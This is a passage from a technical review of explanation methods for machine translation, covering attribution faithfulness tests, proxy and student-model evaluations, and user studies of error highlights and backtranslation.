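People do not agree on which words are wrong. In the table, an "error" in the NLLB translations is a word that a professional translator changed, possibly for style. Six translators edited the output in each of two translation directions. When Sarti and colleagues used one translator's changes to predict another's, the average precision was only 0.28, slightly below the best version of xCOMET.

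They then scored each word by how many translators had changed it. A word changed by five of the six is a clearer problem than one changed by a single translator, and a yes-or-no mark does not show this difference. All the measures they report matched these scores better as the number of translators increased. The match improved particularly fast for the variance under dropout, which overtook the standard xCOMET, so the model's instability may help predict where people disagree.

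When tested against only one translator's changes, the best methods had largely overlapping ranges of uncertainty, so a different translator could have produced a different winner. Sarti and colleagues therefore recommend testing with several sets of annotations. These tests don't measure whether highlighted words improve anyone's work, which would require experiments with users.

### Explaining a quality score

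The Eval4NLP workshop's 2021 shared task, a contest among several teams, treated marked errors as explanations. The teams' programs had to give each translation a quality score and identify the words that lowered the score. The organisers compared these words with errors that people had marked.

Here we explain the score an evaluator gives a translation. Suppose an evaluator scores "El doctor terminó su turno" 0.60, and hiding "El" raises the score to 0.75, so "El" lowered the score. Removing a source word to explain "La" is the same procedure, but it explains the translation model's probability for that word.

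Leiter and colleagues say that contests of this kind test only whether explanations are plausible. They still count these as explanations; they call a metric explainable if the metric itself or a separate program can make the metric's decision process or output clearer to a certain audience.

This broad definition reflects their different goals for explainable metrics. An explanation of the output can be enough to make scores more accessible or to help people annotate translations faster. To diagnose and improve a metric, a developer needs to know how it produced the score. Explanations can also help researchers decide whether to trust a metric. Leiter and colleagues describe researchers who distrusted the metric BERTScore because it gave a nonsensical text 0.74. But BERTScore's scores usually fall in a narrow part of its range, so 0.74 may not have been high. Explaining this might have cleared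 up the misunderstanding, whereas marking the wrong words would not have.

### Whose internal values an explanation uses

Every program in this section computes internal values, but an explanation reveals something about a translation model only if it uses that model's computation. The table shows what each kind of explanation uses.

| Explanation | What it is about | Whose computation it uses |
|---|---|---|
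| xTower's text | Why the translation is wrong | xTower's, and xCOMET's if xCOMET marked the errors |
| Answer to "Why did you write 'La'?" | Claims to be about the translation model's choice | The translation model's, but in a later run |
| Reasoning text before the translation | Claims to be about the coming choice | The translation model's, before it writes the translation |
| xCOMET's error spans | Which words are probably wrong | The evaluator's |
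| Surprisal, entropy and variance under dropout | Where the translation model was uncertain | The translation model's |
| Words that lowered a quality score | Why the evaluator gave the score | The evaluator's |

Only the uncertainty measures are calculated directly from the translation model's numbers. Surprisal and output entropy require only its probabilities, while dropout and attention entropy require access to the network itself. The model's own answers and reasoning text also come from its computation, but they are statements that have to be tested for truth.

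An evaluator's internal values cannot explain why the translation model made an error. For example, gradients might show that xCOMET marked the article "El" because of "her". That would explain xCOMET's marking, but "her" may have had no effect on the translation model's output, which may be why the model made the mistake.

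## Testing whether an explanation is accurate

Researchers test an explanation of "La" indirectly, because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a translation to check it against. If "her" led the model to write "La", removing, keeping or replacing "her" should have effects that doing the same to other words does not.

### Removing the named words, or keeping only those

Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the most common measures for testing scores of word importance. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output's probability when the tester removes the words that the explanation names. Sufficiency is the fall when she keeps only those words:

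comprehensiveness = P(y | x) − P(y | x without the named words)

sufficiency = P(y | x) − P(y | only the named words)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, sufficiency close to zero. The table compares two explanations of "La", which has a probability of 0.70 given the complete sentence (all numbers are invented).

| Named word | P(La) without it | Comprehensiveness | P(La) with only this word | Sufficiency |
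|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| The | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

"Her" is the better explanation by both measures, but the measures can disagree. If the sentence also contained "herself", removing "her" might change little, although "her" alone would still be enough to produce "La". Conversely, a word may be necessary but useless without another word. An explanation can also score well just by naming more words. One that names all five source words has a perfect sufficiency score of zero but explains nothing, so a fair comparison needs explanations of the same length.

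For the contrastive question, the tester should use the log-ratio of "La" to "El" instead of P(La). Suppose "El" has a probability of 0.20 when only "her" is left and 0.45 when only "The" is left. The log-ratio is then 1.01 for "her", almost the same as the 1.03 for the complete sentence, and −0.41 for "The". When only "The" is left, the model would write "El", but the tester could not tell this from P(La) = 0.30 alone.

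Prediction difference has an unfair advantage in this test. It ranks words by how far P(La) falls when each is missing, which is the comprehensiveness of a single word. If the tester removes one word in the same way, no other method can score higher. That result wouldn't be evidence that prediction difference is more accurate, because the test repeats its calculation.

### The trouble with broken sentences

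The main objection to both measures, as with deletion scores, is that the model never saw such broken text in training, so P(La) may fall because the text is broken. This objection applies more strongly to sufficiency, since "her" on its own is not a sentence.

Li and colleagues used an explanation method to choose one source word and one word from the target prefix. They gave a trained German-to-English Transformer only those two words, masked the rest, and measured how well it could still predict the word it had chosen when it saw the full context. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to that word. A model that always gave it a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

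Given only the words chosen by input × gradient, which Li and colleagues call weighted gradient, the Transformer had a perplexity of 13,400. The English vocabulary had 8,876 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have had a perplexity of 8,876. The Transformer did worse because it gave high probability to wrong tokens when it saw only fragments. With words chosen by prediction difference, its perplexity was 54.3, but a new network trained on such fragments had a perplexity of 5.5. The words contained much of the necessary information, but the original model could not use it in that form.

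Broken sentences can also change which explanation method ranks highest. On two of three larger datasets, the masked Transformer ranked attention above the gradient norm, while a network trained on fragments ranked them the other way around. When Li and colleagues drew random samples from a Chinese-to-English test set, the masked Transformer ranked the methods in the same order as on the full set in only 53–75% of samples, compared with at least 97% for the trained networks.

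### Damaging the words rated important

He and colleagues addressed the objection by damaging sentences in three ways. They used integrated gradients to score each source word's importance to the whole translation. They then deleted the one to five highest-ranked words, replaced their embeddings with zeros, or substituted other words, and measured the loss in BLEU each time. A result that holds for all three methods is less likely to be caused by the peculiarities of one.

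Perturbing any five words will harm a translation, so the test also needed other ways of choosing words for comparison. One chose words by their attention in the last layer. The others ignored the model and chose random words, random content words, or frequent words other than the 50 most common. In Chinese-to-English translation, the words chosen by integrated gradients caused the greatest loss in quality, whichever kind of perturbation was used. With five words perturbed, BLEU was more than 4 points lower than with random words and about 1 point lower than with attention. Perturbing content words or frequent words was on the whole only slightly more harmful than perturbing random ones.

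Replacing the five top-ranked words with zeros lowered the Transformer's BLEU score by 55%, probably about 13 points from the 23.57 it had scored on a sample of 500 sentences. Most of that loss would have occurred with random words too, so only the difference is evidence for the method. Integrated gradients, attention and random choice came in the same order in an older recurrent network and in five other translation directions, including English to Japanese.

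He and colleagues also tried erasure, which replaces one word at a time with zeros and ranks the words by the loss in BLEU. Erasure did best when they perturbed a single word, as expected, because it makes the same measurement as the test. When they perturbed two or more words, integrated gradients did better, even though erasure had the advantage of using human reference translations. The effects of removing single words are therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing several.

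He and colleagues also ran a test on unaltered sentences. A source word that the model failed to translate properly should have contributed little to the output. Annotators found 553 such under-translated words in 178 of the 500 translations, and the researchers marked the 15% of words with the lowest importance as probable omissions. They scored each method by F1, which is 1 if it finds all the omissions and marks nothing else. Integrated gradients scored 0.342, erasure 0.192 and attention 0.119. None of the methods finds omissions reliably, but their ranking supports the results with perturbed sentences, and the objection about broken input does not apply to this test.

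These results concern a word's importance to a whole translation. A source word that produces several target words can affect BLEU more than one that only determines the gender of an article. In Chinese-to-English translation, source words linked to two or more target words made up 8.7% of all words but received 14.6% of the importance.

### Predicting the translator's choice from a few words

Li and colleagues avoid the problem of unfamiliar fragments by training a new network on them, which they call a proxy model. They define an explanation method's fidelity by how well the best possible proxy could predict the translation model's choices from the top-ranked words alone:

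score = min over Q of the average of −log Q(w* | top-ranked words)

Here Q is the proxy and w* is the word to which the translation model gives the highest probability, whether or not it is correct. The top-ranked words are the k highest-scoring words in the source and the k highest-scoring words in the target prefix. A lower score is better. Nobody can search all possible proxies or average over all possible sentences, so Li and colleagues approximate the score:

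1. They run the translation model on sentence pairs under teacher forcing. At every position they record w* and the words that the explanation method ranks highest.
2. They train three kinds of network (feed-forward, recurrent and self-attention) to predict w* from those words.
3. They test the networks on new sentences and report the lowest perplexity.

For example, a method might explain "doctora" by selecting "doctor" from the source and "La" from the prefix. A proxy could easily predict "doctora" from these words, but it would do badly if the method had selected "finished" instead of "doctor".

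The table gives the results at k = 1 for a small Transformer with two layers. Li and colleagues trained it on 167,000 German-to-English sentence pairs from IWSLT14. The last column, 1 divided by the perplexity, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the proxy gave to the translation model's choices.

| Explanation method | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 5.5 | 0.18 |
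| Gradient norm | 10.7 | 0.09 |
| Attention | 13.8 | 0.07 |
| Weighted gradient | 119.5 | 0.008 |

The order was the same for Chinese and French, for larger models trained on WMT data, and for prefixes that the translation model had generated. Naming more words lowered the perplexity for every method without changing the order. The gaps between methods were less consistent. On the WMT data, the gradient norm was only slightly ahead of attention for German (15.1 against 17.0) but far ahead for French (11.8 against 41.1).

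Fidelity and the alignment error rate can also rank explanation methods differently. On the WMT Chinese-to-English data, the gradient norm had better fidelity than attention, but attention matched the human links better. Fidelity also covers target words with no counterpart in the source, which the alignment error rate skips. These made up 5–9% of the words in the annotated test sets.

The test does not settle which method is accurate, because a proxy network learns repeated patterns more easily, whether or not they reflect what the translation model relied on. Li and colleagues counted the distinct combinations of selected words and output word that each method produced. They found 1.62 million for prediction difference and 2.62 million for weighted gradient, and suggest that this difference may be one reason for the ranking.

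In the doctor's sentence, a method that always selects "The" to explain "La" would be very regular. Given "The" at the start of a sentence, a proxy can predict an article and has about an even chance of getting its gender right. Given only "her", it can predict the likely gender but may not predict an article, because many sentences with "her" do not begin with one. If the proxy gets one source word per prediction, selecting "The" could therefore score better than selecting "her", even though "her" is the right answer to "Why 'La' rather than 'El'?"

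The selection of words can also reveal the model's output to the proxy, because gradients and prediction difference are calculated for a particular output word, w*. For example, in sentences containing both "doctor" and "her", a method might select "her" whenever the model writes "La" and "doctor" whenever it writes "El". The proxy could then learn to predict the gender from which word was selected, even if the translation model had ignored the pronoun. Attention does not have this advantage because its weights at a given step are the same for every candidate word. This may explain some of attention's lower rank, but the published figures do not show how much.

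### Giving the explanation to a student model

An explanation has high simulatability if it helps a person or another model predict what the system will do. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested this with a student model that learns to translate using explanations taken from a trained teacher model. They add the explanation to the whole source sentence.

They computed attribution maps for three language pairs: German, French and Arabic to English. The student had the same design as the Marian-MT teacher but started untrained. For each sentence pair, they combined the map with the attention scores in the student's encoder by adding, averaging, multiplying or replacing the scores. Multiplication worked best:

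attention output = softmax((QKᵀ / √d) ⊙ E) V

The matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values. E is the map rescaled between 0 and 1, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. A map entry of 0 sets the corresponding score to zero before the softmax, and an entry of 1 leaves it unchanged. At test time, the student received a new source sentence with its map and had to translate the sentence.

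The table shows the BLEU scores with multiplication, using maps computed for human reference translations. Layer gradient × activation is input × gradient applied to the encoder's last layer. GradientSHAP adds some noise to the input, then averages gradients at random points between the noisy input and randomly chosen baselines.

| Maps given to the student | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
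| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 |
| Input × gradient | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |

The largest gains were 20.0 points for German, 28.8 for French and 27.9 for Arabic. Random maps lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points and nearly diagonal maps lowered it by 3 to 4, so the gains did not come simply from interfering with the student's attention.

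A test of accuracy should use the teacher's own output as the target, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the teacher's translations. They computed maps for those translations and scored the student by how closely it reproduced the translations. Without maps, the student scored 54.6 for German, 53.4 for French and 59.5 for Arabic. The best maps raised these scores to 75.4, 83.0 and 82.8. Attention and value zeroing again ranked highest, and GradientSHAP ranked lowest.

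### Whether the maps give away the translation

A gain of 28.8 BLEU is suspiciously large for a student that learns from the same sentence pairs as before. The map for a test sentence comes from the translation that the student has to produce. It has one column per target token, so it can reveal the translation's length and which source words its tokens correspond to, in order. In ordinary use, nobody could compute such a map before knowing the translation.

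Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting, in which the explanation may depend on the true target sentence, and describe the maps as an auxiliary "memory" for reconstructing it. They ask readers to treat the scores as "relative indicators of explanation quality rather than as standard test-set performance". The size of a gain is therefore not evidence of better translation. The comparison between methods could still be fair, but only if their maps contain about the same amount of information about the target sentence.

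An earlier experiment gives reason to doubt that a large gain requires an explanation. In *Quantifying the Overlap*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025) gave students maps based on parts of speech. An entry was 1 if the source and target words were the same part of speech, and 0 otherwise. "Doctor" and "doctora" would get a 1 because both are nouns, but so would "shift" and "doctora". Such a map describes two texts and contains nothing from a translation model.

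| Maps given to the student | French to English | Spanish to Italian | German to English | English to Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.79 | 29.05 | 16.85 | 13.93 |
| Parts of speech | 43.46 | 40.57 | 21.05 | 21.94 |
| Attention | 40.00 | 36.74 | 22.41 | 38.67 |
| Value zeroing | 39.95 | 38.40 | 23.69 | 26.35 |
| Gradient norm | 30.02 | 29.07 | 16.74 | 15.43 |

For French and Spanish, the part-of-speech maps helped more than any explanation. The comparison is slightly uneven because the attribution maps kept only the strongest link in each row, while the part-of-speech maps kept every match. For English to Danish, attention maps helped far more than part-of-speech maps, so attention can contain useful information beyond word classes. But the French and Spanish results show that a student can gain more than 10 points from information about the reference translation alone. The random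 and diagonal maps in the later study cannot rule out this source of improvement, since neither describes the target words.

Using the teacher's own translations only changes which translation leaks. An explanation of the teacher should contain information specific to the teacher, but a student could score well without that information.

The maps worked in the student's encoder, which adds to the doubt. The encoder connects source positions with each other, but an attribution map connects source tokens with target tokens. The column for "terminó", the third target word, would therefore affect how the encoder treats the third source position, which is "finished" here but could be an unrelated word in another sentence. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this success counterintuitive at first, and suggest that the encoder makes information about the future translation available to the whole sequence.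 If they are right, at least part of the gain comes from the leak.

The maps rarely helped in the cross-attention, which does connect source and target positions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that a map fits only one fixed translation, so it becomes misleading as soon as the student produces a different word.

They also trained a small Transformer, the Attributor, to reconstruct each map from the source sentence and its translation. The more often the Attributor identified the map's top three source tokens for a target token, the more that type of map had helped the student (correlations of about 0.88 to 0.97). A map is therefore useful to the student if a Transformer can learn to predict its main links from the two texts. This is a sensible account of what helps a student, but a useful map isn't necessarily accurate. If the teacher relied on "shift" in one sentence and on "her" in the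 next, an accurate map would be irregular and might help the student less than a more regular one.

### Why the studies rank attention differently

Li and colleagues ranked attention third of four methods, behind the gradient norm. Nourbakhsh and colleagues ranked it first or second of eight with Marian-MT maps, well ahead of the gradient norm. Li and colleagues predicted the translation model's choices, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues' main student experiments used human translations as targets. This difference is not the main reason the rankings disagree, because attention kept its high rank when the students had to reproduce the teacher's output.

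The studies use different parts of an explanation. With k = 1, Li and colleagues keep only the top source word and the top prefix word for each prediction. This selects the wrong source word when an attention head puts most of its weight on the source of the previous target word, as Kobayashi and colleagues observed in early layers. A student model receives the whole grid for the sentence. If every column is off by one position, the student can learn to correct for the shift, and the grid still shows the word order.

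The form of the explanation also matters. Li and colleagues pass words to the proxy, whereas a student receives a grid of numbers inside its own attention layers. Attention maps are well suited to this use, and the Attributor reproduced them most easily. However, the result also depends on the operation used to combine the maps with the student's attention. When mBART was the teacher, its attention put high weights on the last source token. For German, those maps raised BLEU from 26.1 to 39.0 with multiplication but lowered it slightly with the other three operations. With this teacher, value zeroing outperformed attention in all three language pairs.

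Both studies tested a product of embeddings and gradients, with very different results. Li and colleagues added up the numbers for each word, so positive and negative values could cancel out, and this method performed far worse than all the others. Nourbakhsh and colleagues took the length of each vector, and input × gradient did about as well as the gradient norm. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study reduced a vector to one score, so Li and colleagues' result is not enough to conclude that input × gradient is inaccurate in general.

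Neither study makes the most interesting comparison, between prediction difference and value zeroing. Prediction difference ranked first in the study by Li and colleagues, which did not test value zeroing, and was not among the eight methods in the other study. He and colleagues found integrated gradients better than attention at identifying words whose loss damages a translation, while the students learned more from attention. These findings can both be true, because attention maps seem to be good at showing which parts of two sentences belong together, while gradients or deletion are better at finding a few words on which the output depends. Explaining the gender of "La" requires finding the words it depends on, so attention's high rank in the student experiments is little reason to prefer it here.

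### A procedure for testing an explanation

Suppose an explanation attributes the choice of "La" rather than "El" to "her". An analyst with access to the model's probabilities can test it as follows:

1. Write down the prediction and the measure before running anything. Here, the log-ratio of "La" to "El" should fall below zero without "her" and stay above zero without "shift".
2. Remove the named word in at least two ways, for instance by deletion and by substitution. Do the same with randomly chosen words, always removing as many words as the explanation names.
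3. Keep only the named word. Check how much probability goes to words other than "La" and "El", since a large share suggests that the fragment has confused the model.
4. Change the word in a complete, natural sentence, here by replacing "her" with "his". This avoids broken input but requires a suitable replacement, which many words do not have.
5. Repeat the test on other sentences of the same kind, including some that the model translates wrongly.

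An analyst choosing an explanation method for regular use can add a proxy or student test on new sentences. The target should be the model's own choices. The test should compare the method's maps with maps made only from the two texts, such as part-of-speech matches, and with maps from a different translation model for the same translation. If those maps help the proxy or student just as much, the test has not shown that the original maps contain anything specific to the model.

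| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Removing "her" reverses the choice, removing random words does not, and "her" alone preserves it | The model relied on "her" for the gender in this sentence |
| Removing "her" changes little, but "her" alone preserves the choice | "Her" is enough, and another word probably supplies the same information |
| Removing "her" reverses the choice, but "her" alone does not preserve it | "Her" is needed together with other words, so the explanation is incomplete, unless the fragment confused the model |
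| Removing "her" changes little, and "her" alone does not preserve the choice | The test does not support the explanation |
| Deletion reverses the choice, but substitution does not | No conclusion yet, because the damage or the substitute may have caused the difference |
| "His" produces "El" in a complete sentence | The pronoun affects the gender, by a route that the test does not identify |
| The prediction holds in most of the other sentences | The explanation probably applies to this kind of sentence |
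| A proxy predicts the model's choices better with one method's words | Those words are more informative on average, which does not prove any single explanation |
| A student improves with the maps, but just as much with part-of-speech maps | The maps help reconstruct the translation, and their accuracy remains untested |

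## Testing whether people understand and can use an explanation

An analyst can test an explanation's accuracy with a model and a set of sentences, but testing whether it is meaningful requires people. Researchers can ask participants to rate the explanation, predict what the system will do, or use the explanation to make a decision.

### Ratings, predictions and decisions

In a rating study, translators might score the explanation "The model uses the pronoun to choose the doctor's gender" from 1 to 5 for clarity and helpfulness. This is quick, but it only measures their impression.

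A prediction study measures simulatability. The translators see new source sentences, such as "The engineer finished his shift", and predict which article the model will write. A second group does the same without the explanation:

gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

If the shares are 80% and 60%, the gain is 20 percentage points. The sentences have to be new, because an explanation of "La" reveals that the model wrote "La". The model also has to mistranslate some of them, because anyone who knows Spanish can predict a correct translation, such as "El ingeniero" for the engineer, without an explanation.

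In a decision study, people use the explanation for a task, such as deciding whether to send a translation to a patient. This is closest to real use, but better decisions don't prove that people understood the explanation, since any warning might make them more careful. Conversely, translators who have learned that the model uses pronouns may predict its behavior well but gain nothing when they work on a text without pronouns. Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023), in *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, point to growing evidence that prediction tasks do not reliably show how useful an explanation is in practice. They also doubt that comparisons with human-written explanations reliably show this.

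One experiment shows how far ratings and decisions can diverge. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether they could safely share Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance with a neighbour. Ten of the 20 translations were good enough. Participants decided first without help and then with one of four kinds of help:

- error highlights from xCOMET, marked on the Spanish text
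- a short written assessment by a language model
- a backtranslation, which is the Spanish text translated back into English by another system
- a table of questions about the English text, with answers taken from the original and from the backtranslation

| Help | Correct decisions | Changed from correct to wrong | Helpfulness (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
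| Written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 4.39 | 4.11 |
| Backtranslation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 4.39 | 4.06 |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 4.39 | 4.22 |

Participants rated the last three as equally helpful. But the written assessments led them to abandon a correct decision nearly twice as often as the backtranslations did. Ki and colleagues call such changes over-reliance. A developer who collected only ratings would have missed the difference.

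They also measured confidence-weighted accuracy. Each correct decision adds the participant's confidence (from 1 to 5, divided by 5), and each wrong one subtracts it. Someone who is right with a confidence of 5 and wrong with a confidence of 1 averages (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.4, while someone who is fully confident both times averages zero. Confidence-weighted accuracy was 0.49 with the question table and 0.24 with the error highlights.

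The differences between kinds of help are probably less certain than reported. About 18 people used each kind, and each person made 20 decisions. The reported standard errors of 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points are what 360 independent decisions would give, but decisions by the same person are not independent. The translation errors were also artificial changes to human translations.

None of the four kinds of help explains how the translation model chose its words. If the neighbour's text were "El doctor terminó su turno", a backtranslation might read "The doctor finished his shift", and the English speaker would notice "his". She would learn that something may be wrong but not why, and the system that translated the text back into English could have introduced the mistake. Ki and colleagues cite a similar finding in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru and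 colleagues, 2023), where backtranslation helped physicians detect critical errors better than quality scores did. They also cite an earlier study in which backtranslation made people more confident without improving their decisions, so its value seems to depend on the task.

### Learning where a speech translator fails

A person who uses a system every day can learn what kinds of mistakes it makes. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, by Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), tests this with a game. Participants hear a French passage and see an English translation of each sentence by Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI. They can request a professional translation of any sentence before a separate program uses the English text to answer a multiple-choice question.

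A correct answer earns 12 points, minus an equal share for each sentence whose translation is requested. In a four-sentence passage, a correct answer earns 9 points after one request, 6 after two, and none after four. A wrong answer loses 6 points. Of the 16 passages, 11 contained a translation error that would cause a wrong answer. Someone who never requested a translation would therefore end with 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6 points, and someone who requested every translation would get every answer right and end with zero. To score well, a participant must recognise which sentences contain a harmful error.

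Han and colleagues assigned 45 crowd workers to three groups of 15. One group had no further help, one saw a transcription of the French speech, and one saw error spans marked by xCOMET. The table gives average scores, with the number of people in brackets where the results are split by knowledge of French.

| Help | Correct answers | Score, everyone | Score, basic French | Score, intermediate | Score, fluent |
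|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 | 39.6 (5) | 30.0 (5) | 71.0 (5) |
| Transcription | 68.0% | 49.8 | 34.0 (4) | 56.7 (6) | 54.2 (5) |
| Error spans | 70.0% | 38.5 | 41.8 (4) | 34.1 (7) | 43.0 (4) |

With error spans, the share of correct answers was 5.4 percentage points higher than without help, or nearly one more correct answer per person. But the average score was 8.3 points lower, because people often requested a new translation of any sentence with a highlight. Han and colleagues call this over-reliance, meaning that participants followed the highlights without judging whether the marked error mattered to the question. Ki and colleagues use the term in a slightly different sense. The error spans were probably also better than a real user would get, since xCOMET compared each translation with the correct English text.

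Transcriptions raised the average score by 2.9 points, or 44 points in total across 15 people, so one unusually good player could account for the gain. The whole gain came from the intermediate group, which scored 26.7 points higher with transcriptions, while the basic and fluent groups scored lower. Han and colleagues suggest that fluent speakers may have read the transcription instead of listening carefully.

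All these comparisons are uncertain because the groups were small. Even if the 240 answers in each condition were independent, the difference in accuracy between two conditions would have a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, so the gains of 5.4 and 3.4 points could be due to chance. Han and colleagues tested the effect of the conditions on scores only within the intermediate group, where transcriptions did clearly better than no help. But that group had only 18 members, and they had formed it partly from quality ratings that participants gave during the experiment.

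The evidence that people learned something during the game is better. Fluent and intermediate speakers improved from passage to passage, while people with basic French mostly did not. Incomplete or unnatural English was one of the easiest signs of a bad translation to learn. The topic was the hardest, although Whisper translated passages about sport worse than passages about science. These trends combine all three conditions, and the comparison between conditions uses total scores. A higher total with transcriptions could mean that people played better from the start, so it is plausible, but not yet certain, that transcriptions help people learn where the system fails.

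#### Whether a transcription is an accurate explanation

Whisper can translate French speech into English without first transcribing it. Han and colleagues had the same model transcribe the speech, and argue that a transcription offers clues about misheard speech even when the model did not use it to translate.

Suppose a speaker says "la mer" ("the sea"), and a model translates the speech as "the mother" and transcribes it as "la mère", which sounds the same as "la mer". A user who knows some French will conclude that the system misheard. It would be false to say that the model translated the text "la mère", because it never received that text as input. A weaker claim, that the recording misleads the model in the same way in both tasks, could be true.

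An analyst could test the weaker claim by adding words to the recording that make the sea the only sensible reading. If the claim is true, the transcription should change to "la mer" and the translation to "the sea". Across many recordings, the two outputs should also be wrong about the same words far more often than by chance. Han and colleagues measured how transcriptions affected people, not how often the two outputs shared an error. Until someone runs such a test, a developer should not present a transcription as the reason for the translation. It is a second output that, much like a backtranslation, may help users spot a mistake.

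### Highlights for professional editors

Professional translators often post-edit, which means correcting a machine translation. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied whether highlighted words help them. Of the 42 professionals in the study, 24 edited under the conditions the researchers compared, 12 from English to Italian and 12 from English to Dutch. The others prepared one set of highlights or judged the results.

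The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, translated by the open model NLLB. Three editors in each direction saw no highlights, and the rest saw highlights from one of three sources: words that at least two of three other professionals had changed, errors predicted by xCOMET, or words where the translation model's probabilities varied most under dropout. Sarti and colleagues also planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing negation or a wrong number.

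The table shows how many of the planted errors each source highlighted and how many the editors corrected. The last two columns give the average number of major errors of any kind that remained in a sample of the edited text.

| Source of highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
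| Other translators | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| xCOMET | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |

Sarti summarises the result as 15–20% fewer critical errors with highlights, but these figures are percentage points. The share of planted errors that editors missed fell from 56% without highlights to 37–40% with them, a drop of 16 to 19 points, or about 30% in relative terms. Each percentage comes from 13 errors and six editors.

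#### Why better highlights did not help more

Editors corrected about as many planted errors with highlights based on the work of three professionals as with the other two kinds, even though the professionals' highlights should be the most reliable. Sarti and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between the sources in overall quality or speed. The professionals' highlights were associated with the fewest major errors in Italian and the most in Dutch, and the reverse was true of highlights based on the model's uncertainty. With three editors per condition in each language, differences between individuals could easily produce this pattern or hide a real effect of the highlights.

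Editors may also find most problems on their own. Across conditions, they agreed on 73% of the characters they changed, although the highlights overlapped by only 15–39%. Highlights may also work partly as a reminder to be careful. Neither the professionals' highlights nor xCOMET's covered one planted acronym error, yet editors who worked with them corrected it in 58% and 25% of cases, respectively, while editors without highlights never did. Either having highlights made these editors check more carefully in general, or they happened to be more careful people.

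A group of editors shown randomly placed highlights would have helped separate these possibilities, but Sarti and colleagues used random highlights only in a calculation. The study therefore can't show how much of the benefit depends on where the highlights are.

Only the uncertainty highlights came from the translation model's own computation, but that did not make them more useful. Developers therefore can't assume that a more accurate explanation will be more helpful. Accuracy may still matter for explanations that people apply to other sentences. An editor can correct a highlighted word without knowing why it is there, but she would apply a claim such as "the model ignores pronouns" to the next sentence, where it could mislead her if it were false.

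The perfect score for highlighting planted errors is probably misleading too. A person wrote those errors, and a model is likely to have lower confidence in words it would not have generated than in its own mistakes.

#### What the editors thought

Highlights did not consistently make editing faster. With highlights, two thirds of the editors worked up to twice as slowly on biomedical texts, and the same proportion worked up to three times as fast on social media posts. Sarti reports that the benefit came with greater mental effort. The evidence is indirect. Editing took longer when the program had highlighted more of the text, and editors complained about the highlights. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes".

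Most editors also believed that the highlights had not influenced them or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The figures for planted errors suggest that some were wrong. Italian editors with highlights changed 12–16% of the text, compared with 5% for those without, while Dutch editors changed less with highlights than without.

Highlights can also seem more accurate than they are, because people tend to change what they see marked. To measure this, Sarti and colleagues compared the highlights with changes made by editors who had not seen them. Dutch editors who saw xCOMET's highlights were 3.4 times as likely to change a highlighted character as an unhighlighted one, compared with 2.3 times for those who had not seen them. There was no such drop among Italian editors, so the effect may vary between groups of translators.

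### Highlights that compare the two texts

Briakou and colleagues developed highlights that, unlike ordinary error highlights, show what differs between two texts by marking a phrase in each language. These highlights explain the score of a model that detects whether two texts have the same meaning, not the translation system's output.

Suppose "The doctor finished her night shift" becomes "La doctora terminó su turno", which leaves out "night". The program aligns the words of the two sentences, deletes one pair of corresponding phrases at a time, and checks how similar the remaining texts are. It keeps the pair with the highest value of

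similarity after deletion × e^(−length of the pair / length of both sentences)

This version applies when the similarity score after deletion is positive. The second factor lowers the result more for longer highlights. If deleting "night shift" and "turno" gives a similarity of 0.80, the result is 0.80 × e^(−3/11) ≈ 0.61. Deleting "her night shift" and "su turno" might give a similarity of 0.85, but the result is only 0.85 × e^(−5/11) ≈ 0.54. The user therefore sees "night shift" paired with "turno", and a translator can tell at once what is missing.

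Briakou and colleagues tested the highlights in two small studies with bilingual crowd workers. In the first, 12 people per language pair looked for subtle differences in meaning between English and French or English and Spanish. The people with highlights found the differences more accurately and agreed with each other more. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, rose from 0.51 to 0.66 for French and from 0.33 to 0.52 for Spanish. This evidence is encouraging but not firm, because the researchers used a lenient significance level of 0.1.

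In the second study, 40 people looked for critical errors in English translations of Portuguese texts. Highlights helped them find significantly more errors that reversed the meaning of a sentence, such as "harms" in place of "benefits". The highlights did not significantly improve detection of other critical errors, most of which involved whole invented phrases that people could spot without help. The share of reported errors that were real did not improve significantly either.

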